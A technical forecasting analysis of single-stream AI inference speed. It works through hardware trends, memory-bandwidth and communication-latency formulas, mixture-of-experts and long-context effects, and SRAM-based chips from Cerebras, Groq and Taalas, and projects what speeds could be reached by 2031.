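Most of the growth in computing power sold has come from buying more chips. In the data behind the 49% estimate, quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, about 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the computing power sold each quarter by about 40. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% and their combined computing power doubled. The average chip therefore became only about 21% more powerful. Growth in new computing power has also slowed since 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts it at about 2.5-fold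 a year since 2024.

Fleet figures give some information about how much chips have improved. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power rose about 1.8-fold. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which both affect the speed of a single stream. But it measures the chips' total capacity, and suppliers may use all of the improvement to serve more users.

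A test of Rubin shows how much difference that choice can make. Nvidia (2026) published results for the open model Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark based on agents' work. The Rubin results are provisional until the benchmark's organisers verify them.

| | GB300 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at the same time | 48 | 1,024 |
| Total throughput | 2,210 tokens per second | 41,414 tokens per second |
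| Average speed for each user | 56 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second |
| Power | 60 kilowatts | 101 kilowatts |

Total throughput rose almost 19-fold, and throughput per kilowatt 11-fold, but each user received text slightly more slowly. Nvidia chose these two runs to compare throughput at a minimum of 50 tokens per second, so they do not show either machine's top speed. Nvidia reports that Rubin gave each user three to five times the speed when both machines handled the same number of requests at once. The newer hardware can therefore make individual streams much faster if the supplier does not fill it with more users. The three- to five-fold gain exceeds Rubin's 2.8-fold advantage in memory bandwidth, so bandwidth cannot account for all of it.

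### What each rate gives by 2031

If each trend continued unchanged from December 2026 to December 2031, the results would differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

| Measure | Period of the data | Growth per year | Rise in five years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, 47 chips | 2010–2023 | 18% | 2.3 times | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Energy efficiency | 2010–2023 | 26% | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 |
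| GPU price-performance | 2006–2021 | 33% | 4.1 times | 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Bandwidth between Nvidia chips | 2022–2026 | 41% | 5.7 times | three generations only |
| Price-performance of chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 7.3 times | 4.7 to 12.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, leading Nvidia chips | 2022–2026 | 61% | 10.7 times | three generations only |
| World inference capacity | projection | 240% | about 450 times | not given |

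Only world inference capacity grows more than fifty-fold, and a single stream cannot use it. Multiplying the rows together would also be wrong, because the same new chips raise both price-performance and memory bandwidth. Multiplying 7.3 by 10.7 to get a 78-fold rise would count much of the progress twice.

Memory bandwidth is the most relevant row for decoding, but its two estimates are far apart. Rubin helps narrow the gap. Most spending in late 2025 went to Blackwell chips, so they probably produced much of the text that users received in 2026. Services that move from Blackwell to Rubin, which already exists, will get 2.75 times the bandwidth. If bandwidth then grew for four years at the old rate of 18% a year, it would reach about 5.4 times Blackwell's.

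The result also depends on how many times the hardware generation changes in the five years. The last two changes raised bandwidth by an average factor of about 2.6. Two more such changes would give a 6.7-fold rise, and three would give a 17-fold rise. A service that runs on Blackwell today and on a 2030 generation in December 2031 would benefit from three changes, while one that already runs on Rubin would benefit from two. The choice of starting hardware could therefore change the bandwidth part of the forecast by a factor of 2.6.

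## What limits the speed of a single stream

Output speed will rise by less than memory bandwidth if faster memory shortens only part of each forward pass. Ege Erdil worked out how large the remaining part is in *Inference economics of language models*, a 2025 paper for Epoch AI. The paper gives a formula for the time a machine needs to produce one token and identifies communication latency, the fixed delay each time chips exchange results, as the main obstacle to very fast output.

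### One chip

A chip can read a model's weights and do arithmetic with them at the same time, so the slower task sets the pace:

> time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*

*N* is the number of parameters, *p* the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the batch size and *C* the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The 2 appears because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

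Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading 140 gigabytes takes 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one stream takes 0.14 milliseconds. The chip could therefore produce at most 24 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. It could serve about 300 streams before arithmetic took as long as reading. (A real H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so this model needs at least two.)

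On small machines, the formula comes close to measured speeds. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates a minimum of 14.1 milliseconds per token for the model Mistral 7B on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and reports an actual time of 15.4 milliseconds. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports actual times 12% to 27% above the formula's minimum.

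Data-centre chips can fall much further short of their peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested single streams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An L4 used about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100, which has faster memory, used only 27%. The study attributes the gap to the time the host processor takes to start each kernel (a small program) on the chip. Faster memory does not shorten that delay, so it takes up a larger share of the time on a faster chip.

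### Many chips

If a supplier splits the weights evenly among *n* chips, each chip reads only 1/*n* of them but then has only part of the result of every multiplication. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips have to add up their partial results and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. In Erdil's model, each layer has four multiplications that must run in order. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so one token needs 320 all-reduces.

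The simple version of the model arranges the chips in a square grid, so that each all-reduce involves one row or column of √*n* chips. The data travel around that group twice, in 2(√*n* − 1) hops of about one microsecond each. With a batch small enough for the arithmetic to finish while the chips read the weights, the formula becomes:

> time per token = 2*Lrh*(√*n* − 1) + *pN*/(*nB*)

*L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of all-reduces per layer and *h* the delay per hop. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the communication. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, the formula gives these speeds:

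| Chips | Communication | Reading weights | Time per token | Output speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 tokens per second |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 tokens per second |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 tokens per second |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 5.1 ms | 194 tokens per second |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms | 102 tokens per second |

Calculus gives the best number of chips. The time per token is lowest where one more chip would add as much communication as it saves in reading:

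> best number of chips = (*pN*/*LrhB*)^(2/3)

The fraction in brackets is the 42 milliseconds that one chip needs to read the whole model divided by the 0.32 milliseconds that 320 single hops take. It equals about 133, which gives 26 when raised to the power of two thirds. Adding chips beyond 26 slows the stream. Larger models need more chips and still run more slowly. Epoch AI calculated a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on 11 H100s, 86 for Google's PaLM 540B on 79, and 56 for GPT-4 on 173. The GPT-4 figure relies on a reported description of the model's design.

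### Can suppliers buy speed with idle chips?

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt made an argument about utilisation, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that does useful work, that points to much higher speeds. The three dimensions of a matrix multiplication are the rows of the weight matrix, its columns and the batch. If a supplier uses more chips and smaller batches, each chip's block of work can shrink by a factor of *k* in all three dimensions. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, so it falls by a factor of *k*³, while the amount of data the chip must move is proportional to the block's surface area and falls only by *k*².

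Moving data then becomes the slower task, and the forward pass runs *k*² times faster. Utilisation falls by a factor of *k*, so each token costs *k* times as much. Halving utilisation, for example, would quadruple the speed. If this held without limit, a supplier could already deliver fifty times the current output speed with a *k* of about 7, at about seven times the cost per token.

According to Epoch AI, communication latency keeps suppliers from splitting the work across more chips. Each hop between chips takes about a microsecond, however little data it carries, and a larger grid needs more hops. Adding chips therefore reduces the time each one spends reading data and doing arithmetic, but increases the time spent waiting for communication. In the Llama example, going from 8 chips to 26 makes the stream only 1.5 times as fast, and adding more slows it down.

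The simple version also underestimates the cost of speed. It puts the cost per token of the fastest arrangement at only about three times that of the arithmetic alone, an estimate Epoch AI calls unrealistic because it ignores network bandwidth. Every stream in a batch adds its own data to each all-reduce. For a typical large model on H100s, a batch of 100 can add 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. A supplier that wants high speed therefore has to serve fewer streams at once.

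Erdil's full version includes this cost. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, it gives a speed of 107 tokens per second for each user, at $0.27 per million tokens, when seven chips serve 136 streams. The maximum speed is 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips serving a single stream. At the paper's price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $70 per million tokens, so a stream 1.8 times as fast would cost some 260 times as much per token.

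### Rules of thumb and how well they hold

When the best number of chips is large, the minimum time per token is approximately:

> 3 × (*Lrh*)^(2/3) × (*pN*/*B*)^(1/3)

Speed therefore rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes output only 26% faster. Halving the delay per hop makes it 59% faster. Epoch AI also observes that the number of layers in a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, grows roughly with the fourth root of its size. Under the formula, speed then falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

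Measured speeds fit the square-root rule quite well. Reiner Pope and colleagues at Google measured the shortest times per token for three PaLM models on TPU v4 chips. Epoch AI compared these times, and the speeds of the fastest Llama 3 services on Nvidia hardware in 2024, with the rule. The predictions below start from the smallest model in each family, which took 4 milliseconds per token for PaLM 8B and ran at 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B.

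| Model | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 11 ms | 13 ms |
| PaLM 540B | 33 ms | 32 ms |
| Llama 3 70B | 135 tokens per second | about 150 tokens per second |

For Llama 3 405B the rule gives 56 tokens per second, which Epoch AI also found consistent with the leading services.

These comparisons test how speed changes with size more than they test absolute speeds. The Llama services reached 41% and 64% of their theoretical maximum speeds, which were 966 and 235 tokens per second respectively. The paper warns against overstating the agreement, because the rule omits several effects that appear to cancel each other out.

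The evidence for the cube-root rule is thinner. Groq's chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. Groq's services were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based ones, roughly in line with the cube root of 24, which is 2.9. But this is only one comparison, and Groq's chips differ from Nvidia's in many other ways, so it doesn't prove the rule.

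The cube-root rule also applies only to a service that runs near its top speed. In the eight-chip row of the table above, reading takes most of the time, and doubling the bandwidth would make output 1.7 times as fast. A standard tier, which runs far below its machine's limit, can therefore gain more from faster memory than a fast tier.

### Fixed delays and three generations of chips

Erdil's full version replaces the one-microsecond hop with figures from Nvidia's communication software. Starting an all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds before any hops, and launching each multiplication takes about 4 microseconds more. Over 320 steps, the delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit Llama 3 70B to less than 290 tokens per second even if memory were infinitely fast.

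Such delays have long been part of the case against very high speeds. An earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, noted that an A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one that uses the chip efficiently. A model with 200 efficient multiplications in a row would take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, which is close to the standard speed of leading models in 2026.

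Epoch AI used the full version to compare three generations of Nvidia chips on Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding.

| Chip | Maximum output speed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 tokens per second | 102 |
| A100 | 132 tokens per second | 32 |
| H100 | 152 tokens per second | 24 |

The maximum rose 26% in the first step and 15% in the second. At a fixed cost per token, each generation increased speed by about 25% over a wide range of speeds and halved the number of chips needed. If that continued, three more generations would roughly double output speed by 2031. A fifty-fold rise would take between 17 and 18 generations, or about 35 years at one generation every two years.

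### What Blackwell changes

Epoch AI's paper left open whether Blackwell would follow the same pattern. Nvidia's published comparisons suggest much larger gains. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that hardware and software improvements together gave each user ten times as many tokens per second as Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia also reports a gain of three to five times from Blackwell to Rubin at an equal number of requests, again far above 25%. These comparisons make the 25% figure look too low for the newest machines, but they do not refute it, because neither holds the cost per token fixed and both come from the company that sells the chips.

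One possible explanation is the way the chips are connected. The full version of Erdil's model assumes machines of eight chips and adds about 5 microseconds to each all-reduce whenever the number of machines doubles. For 24 chips in three machines, that comes to 8 microseconds per all-reduce. A GB300 rack joins 72 chips in a single fast network, according to Nvidia, so a group of 24 would avoid the extra delay.

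*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study from Nvidia's research division, comes closest to testing these ideas on Blackwell. It models a Blackwell-based chip with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. For a single stream of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, it calculates speeds of 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128. The last figure is almost fourteen times Erdil's maximum for the H100.

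Most of the difference comes from the assumed delay. The study counts three exchanges per layer, each lasting 0.2 microseconds on small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds on large ones. On 128 chips, communication takes 0.36 milliseconds per token, about a tenth of the 3.5 milliseconds of fixed delays in Erdil's model. Recent measurements of small all-reduces show how long such exchanges take on real machines.

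| Source | Hardware | Time per small all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm* | H100 | 2.54 microseconds |
| | H200 | 2.46 microseconds |
| | B300 (Blackwell) | 3.33 microseconds |
| Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters* | 4 GB200 chips (Blackwell), older software | 11.0 microseconds |
| | 4 GB200 chips, new software | 2.37 microseconds |
| Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search* | 16 H20 chips in two machines | 33 microseconds |

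The best results are well below the fixed delays in Erdil's model but above those Davies and colleagues assumed. At 2.5 microseconds each, 320 all-reduces would take 0.8 milliseconds and limit Llama 3 70B to about 1,250 tokens per second. This limit is roughly eight times the H100 maximum in Erdil's table, but it leaves out the time to read weights and launch kernels.

Better software produced most of this progress, but it may bring little more on current chips. Shen and colleagues reduced the overhead to within 7% of the hardware's minimum. Newer chips have not helped so far, since the B300 took longer per all-reduce than the H100. Slow systems like Liu's cluster are still easy to speed up. Launching the operation took most of its 33 microseconds, and Liu notes that better launching methods cut the time to about 10.

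The theoretical speeds for Blackwell also need to be adjusted downward. When Davies and colleagues checked their formula against a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, the simulated speeds were 44% to 64% of the calculated ones. A single large multiplication on a real H100 took five times as long as predicted, mostly because of software delays. *How fast can an LLM go?* found a similar shortfall when it compared a simpler formula with public benchmark results for Llama 3 70B. Most results were 20% to 50% of the theoretical performance, and the gap grew as more chips shared the model, probably because the formula left out communication between chips.

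At ordinary speeds, communication takes up a small share of decoding time. In one workload that Wang, Li and Zhao profiled, all-reduces took 1.68 milliseconds of a 14.73-millisecond decoding step, so eliminating them would have made decoding only 13% faster. But if everything else in that step became fifty times faster, the step would still take 1.94 milliseconds, and decoding would be only 7.6 times as fast. A fifty-fold rise requires a step of 0.29 milliseconds, less than a fifth of the time the all-reduces alone take now.

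### A fifty-fold rise from one change alone

The rules of thumb imply how much any single factor would have to improve to raise speed fifty-fold on its own. Speed falls with the square root of model size, so the model would have to be 50², or 2,500, times smaller. Speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, so bandwidth would have to be 50³, or 125,000, times higher. Communication latency would have to fall by a factor of 50 to the power of 1.5, or about 354.

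These figures come from applying the rules outside the range where they hold. Faster memory reduces the best number of chips, and 125,000 times more bandwidth would reduce it 2,500-fold. Llama 3 70B starts at only 26 chips, so it would reach a single chip long before then. A single chip doesn't need to communicate with other chips, so from then on speed rises in direct proportion to bandwidth. The exact formula for the simple model therefore gives different answers.

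| Single change | Rule of thumb | Exact formula, Llama 3 70B on H100s | What the exact figure would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2,500 times | about 500 times | a model of 140 million parameters |
| More memory bandwidth | 125,000 times | about 500 times | 1,650 terabytes per second on one chip |
| Lower delay per hop | 354 times | about 425 times | 2.4 nanoseconds per hop among some 1,470 chips |

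All three will still be far out of reach in 2031. Making a model of 140 million parameters match one 500 times its size would be a huge advance. The required bandwidth is 75 times that of a Rubin chip. Even if bandwidth kept growing at 61% a year, as it has in Nvidia's leading chips since 2022, a 500-fold rise over the H100 would take 13 years. As for the delay, light travels only about 70 centimetres in 2.4 nanoseconds, and the electronics at each end of a link also take time.

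The fixed delays in Erdil's full version make increasing bandwidth alone even less promising. One chip with unlimited bandwidth would still need 1.3 milliseconds per token to launch 320 multiplications at 4 microseconds each. That would limit it to about 780 tokens per second, far short of fifty times the H100's speed. Software can avoid some of those launches by merging operations.

Improving both memory bandwidth and communication delay is far more effective than improving bandwidth alone. If bandwidth rose and the delay per hop fell by the same factor, speed would rise by exactly that factor, so fifty-fold improvements in both would be enough. If the delay did not change and two or three more chip generations raised bandwidth 7-fold to 17-fold, a stream already running at its maximum speed would become only 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast under the cube-root rule, or 2.2 to 3.4 times as fast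 under the exact formula for Llama 3 70B.

### Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts

The simple formula assumes a dense model and a short context. Many leading open models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called active parameters, for each token. It chooses 8 of 256 experts in most layers.

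The amount of data that the chips must read then depends on the batch. One stream needs about 3% of the experts in each layer. Different streams choose different experts, so a batch of *b* streams needs, on average, this share:

> 1 − (1 − 8/256)^*b*

With 64 streams, the share is already 87%. A large batch therefore makes the machine read nearly the whole model, while a single stream reads only a small part of it. In Erdil's full version, with speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B reaches 189 tokens per second and DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215. Scaling from the Llama speed, the square-root rule would predict 61 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 based on its total size of 671 billion parameters and 260 based on its active size of 37 billion, so neither size gives the right answer.

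Davies and colleagues calculated a speed of 661 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 Blackwell chips, but they assumed that the machine reads all 671 billion parameters for every token. If it read only the active ones, their formula would give more than three times that speed for a single stream.

Communication also follows a different pattern. Expert parallelism, a common arrangement, puts different experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Liu calculated the limits for a similar DeepSeek model on 16 H20 chips. Splitting every layer across all the chips allowed at most 205 tokens per second for a single stream, with 0.6 milliseconds per token spent reading weights and 4.0 milliseconds on communication delays. Placing whole experts on separate chips allowed only 85 tokens per second, but the machine could hold about 644 requests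 at once instead of 70. A supplier that designs its machines for many users may therefore choose a layout that makes high single-stream speed impossible.

Uneven demand for experts causes a further delay, because every stream in the batch has to wait for the busiest expert. Davies and colleagues estimated that with 64 streams this expert handles about three times the average load, even if the model chooses experts at random.

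Long contexts weaken the cube-root rule in the other direction. The KV cache grows with the text, which makes memory bandwidth more important. In Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token of context. At 100,000 tokens, that comes to 36 gigabytes for each stream, compared with 244 gigabytes for the weights, which all streams share. With seven streams, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. Epoch AI calculated that on H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone would cost about $6 per million output tokens.

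Newer designs reduce this burden. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache of about 60 kilobytes per token, but using that cache takes more arithmetic. At contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, arithmetic, rather than memory, can limit speed, and then faster memory would not help.

Long contexts slow a single stream much less when it is spread over many chips. Davies and colleagues calculate that extending the context of Llama 3 70B from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts its speed from 486 to 378 tokens per second on 8 chips, but only from 2,100 to 1,900 on 128 chips. The prompts in the forecast question are only 10,000 tokens long. At that length, one stream of Mistral Large 2 would read 3.6 gigabytes of cache, or 1.5% as much data as the weights, while a batch of 68 streams would read about as much cache as weights.

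## Chips built for fast output

A graphics chip stores a model's weights in separate memory chips, so each forward pass has to move them into the processor. Cerebras, Groq and Taalas have designed chips that hold the weights inside the processor, and some of these run a model more than ten times as fast as graphics chips. A supplier gets the speedup from switching to such hardware only once, so the forecast depends on how quickly the designs improve afterwards.

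### Memory beside the arithmetic

Groq and Cerebras use SRAM (static random-access memory), which ordinary processors use for small, fast caches. SRAM usually takes six transistors per bit. The memory on a graphics card takes one transistor and a capacitor per bit, so it holds far more data in the same area. But SRAM sits next to the arithmetic circuits, and a chip can read all of it at once.

The Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia now sells, has only 500 megabytes of memory but reads it at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times as fast as Rubin. It could read its whole memory 300,000 times a second, compared with 41 times for an H100, which has 80 gigabytes and reads 3.3 terabytes per second. If a dense model fills a chip's memory, the number of full reads per second is also the most tokens per second that one stream can receive.

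### A wafer used whole

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as a single chip. Its WSE-3 processor, which serves GPT-5.6 Sol, has 900,000 cores that share 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second (Cerebras, 2026).

Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras divides it between layers, with several consecutive layers on each wafer. Each wafer passes its result to the next. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token when graphics chips split every layer among themselves. With Cerebras's method, each token needs only as many crossings between wafers as there are wafers, including the return to the first wafer.

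Each crossing took about 5 microseconds on the CS-3, the machine that contains the WSE-3, and takes 2 on its successor, the CS-4, according to the Chinese news report *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (凤凰网, 2026). These delays alone limit the speed of a single stream. The limits below assume that each weight takes one byte, that weights fill every wafer and that each forward pass yields one token.

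| Model size | Wafers | Limit at 5 microseconds | Limit at 2 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 23 | 8,700 tokens per second | 21,700 tokens per second |
| 3 trillion | 69 | 2,900 | 7,200 |
| 10 trillion | 228 | 880 | 2,200 |

Cerebras counts Sol among "multi-trillion-parameter models". At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. If Sol has 3 trillion parameters, crossings between wafers take about 0.35 milliseconds of that, and reading every weight would add at most 0.14 milliseconds. More than half of the time would then go to other work, such as arithmetic and exchanges between cores on the same wafer, so Cerebras has room to improve without faster memory.

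Chip maker Cerebras (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*) and its customer OpenAI both give 750 tokens per second as a maximum speed, while the forecast question asks for a median. Cerebras states that the fast service has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. The 14-fold gain therefore comes from the hardware and its software, not from a smaller or more heavily quantised model.

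Cerebras (2026) launched the CS-4 on 18 August. The rack holds three wafers and delivers twice as much power to each, so the cores can run at a higher clock frequency. According to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*, the three wafers have a combined memory bandwidth of 129,600 terabytes per second. That is 43,200 per wafer, about twice the WSE-3's figure, although the number of cores, the amount of memory and the manufacturing process have not changed.

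Cerebras reports up to twice the speed of the CS-3. Extrapolating from internal tests, it also expects more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. With 8-bit weights, such a model would need the faster links to reach that speed, because crossings of 5 microseconds each would limit it to 880 tokens per second.

### Timing fixed in advance

Groq's design uses many small chips. Nvidia acquired the technology and sells it as Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. The chips split each layer among themselves, so they must exchange results constantly. *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Groq therefore focuses more on shortening the fixed delay before each transfer than on adding bandwidth.

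Nvidia explains that the fixed delay on ordinary systems includes choosing a link, synchronising the two ends and resolving conflicts when two transfers need the same link. Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, does this work before the model starts by assigning every calculation and transfer to a particular clock cycle. A chip can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while it calculates the rest. Scheduling everything in advance makes the chips less flexible than conventional processors at handling work that changes as it runs.

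Artificial Analysis tested the rack on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion parameters. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context did not slow the output. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the 100,000-token test used a private service on 21 August, before release, while the competing figures came from public services. The forecast question counts only services on general sale, so this result would not qualify even if the model were good enough.

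The test also shows that memory bandwidth now matters little on such a machine. The 256 chips together can read 38,400 terabytes per second, so reading Gemma's weights at one byte each takes 0.8 microseconds. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds, so doubling the bandwidth would save almost no time. Further gains have to come from shorter delays, faster arithmetic or more tokens per forward pass.

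### Weights built into the circuit

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so each chip can run only one base model. Its demonstration chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B at more than 17,000 tokens per second per user. Taalas measured this in its own laboratory with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SRAM on the chip holds the KV cache and small sets of extra weights that let customers fine-tune the model.

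Taalas acknowledges that heavy quantisation made this model, the Silicon Llama, somewhat worse than the version on graphics chips. The company's second generation, HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers, and Taalas plans to build a frontier model into it.

Sources disagree on whether Taalas has run DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 12,000 tokens per second. Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports that Taalas has already done this with 30 chips, while The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes it as a simulation. The chip's capacity supports the second account. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (2026) that the current chip holds 8 billion parameters, so 30 of them would hold only 240 billion. Thirty next-generation chips, at up to 20 billion parameters each, would hold up to 600 billion.

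A chip that can run only one model is risky for a supplier that replaces its models every few months. But this forecast holds quality fixed, so a chip with an Astra-level model built in would still count in December 2031, however old the model was.

AMD, a large chip manufacturer, completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on later conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its own line of AI chips and combine it with its graphics processors, but its announcement gives no product date or speed (AMD, 2026).

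### Who measured each speed

| Date | Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Context | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Taalas HC1, Llama 3.1 8B | over 17,000 | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | maker |
| August 2026 | Cerebras WSE-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | not given | maker and customer |
| August 2026 | Cerebras CS-4, gpt-oss-120b | over 4,400 | not given | maker |
| August 2026 | Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 100,000 | Artificial Analysis |
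| August 2026 | Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B | 3,382 | 10,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | Groq 3 LPX, Gemma 4 31B, coding tasks | 4,767 | not given | maker |

The smaller models have the highest speeds. Only the Sol figure comes from a leading model, and it is the lowest in the table. A forecaster who treated 17,000 tokens per second as the state of the art would be comparing a model with 8 billion parameters to a leading model that may be hundreds of times as large.

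OpenAI also has its own chip, Jalapeño. In tests that SemiAnalysis published, it ran DeepSeek R1 at more than 700 tokens per second for a single user, without drafting several tokens at a time. Erdil's model gave a maximum of 215 tokens per second for the equally large DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, even with speculative decoding.

### How many chips a trillion parameters need

A trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, or 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. Dividing that size by the memory capacity of one chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold the weights.

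| Chip | Capacity | Chips at 4 bits | Chips at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 7 | 13 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (in the CS-4) | 44 gigabytes | 12 wafers, in 4 racks | 23 wafers, in 8 racks |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 gigabytes | 1,000, in 4 racks | 2,000, in 8 racks |
| Taalas, next generation | 20 billion parameters | 50 | not applicable |

A CS-4 rack holds about as much memory as an LPX rack (132 and 128 gigabytes, respectively), even though a wafer is far larger than a Groq chip. A CS-4 rack consumes roughly 125 to 135 kilowatts, so running one copy of the model on eight racks takes about a megawatt.

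The real numbers are higher because the KV cache needs space too. The 36-gigabyte cache of one long Mistral Large 2 stream would fill most of a wafer. Nvidia's Rubin chips can avoid this problem by storing the cache and doing the calculations that use it, while the LPX rack handles the rest of each layer. The data then has to travel between the racks repeatedly for every token, which adds delay.

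A supplier must buy all these machines before it can serve the first user, but multiple streams can share them. When a model spans 23 wafers, a single stream keeps only one of them busy at a time, so up to 23 streams can run at once on different wafers without slowing one another down. The cost per token depends heavily on whether the supplier has enough customers to keep the wafers busy.

Graphics chips lose much more throughput when they serve each user faster. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA*, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200. Each token therefore cost roughly thirty times as much to produce. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* concludes that SRAM machines can serve more users at high speeds and reach speeds impossible with ordinary high-bandwidth memory.

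They need a lot of silicon to do this. A Cerebras wafer covers 46,225 square millimetres, while an H100 and a Taalas chip each cover about 815. The 12 wafers in the 4-bit example contain nearly a hundred times as much processor silicon as the seven H100s, not counting the H100s' separate memory chips. Fifty Taalas chips of the present size would cover less area than one wafer.

Machines that rely only on SRAM avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, but their supply depends on how many wafers and racks the makers can produce. SiliconANGLE's *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, discussed plans in July 2026 to increase manufacturing eight to ten times. OpenAI limited the first Ultrafast preview to selected customers and said access would expand as capacity grew. A fast service could therefore exist for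 years before most users can get it, although the forecast question requires only one service on general sale.

### One gain or a series of gains

The memory on a Cerebras wafer has barely grown in five years. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* details the WSE-2, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported how the WSE-3 differed.

| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
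| Manufacturing process | 7 nanometres | 5 nanometres | 5 nanometres |
| Transistors | 2.6 trillion | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| SRAM | 40 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes |

The WSE-3 has 54% more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 10% more memory. SRAM cells have shrunk less than other circuits in recent manufacturing processes, and Cerebras may also have chosen to use the extra transistors for other purposes. If memory grew by another 10% by 2031, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need 11 wafers instead of 12.

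Speed has continued to rise despite this. The CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3, and the delay between wafers has fallen by 60%. In February 2024, Groq announced that its service had led an Artificial Analysis test on Llama 2 70B (Groq, 2024). Its chips at the time read up to 80 terabytes per second, and the Groq 3 reads nearly twice as much. These gains came within the same designs, so suppliers could still increase speed after moving away from graphics chips.

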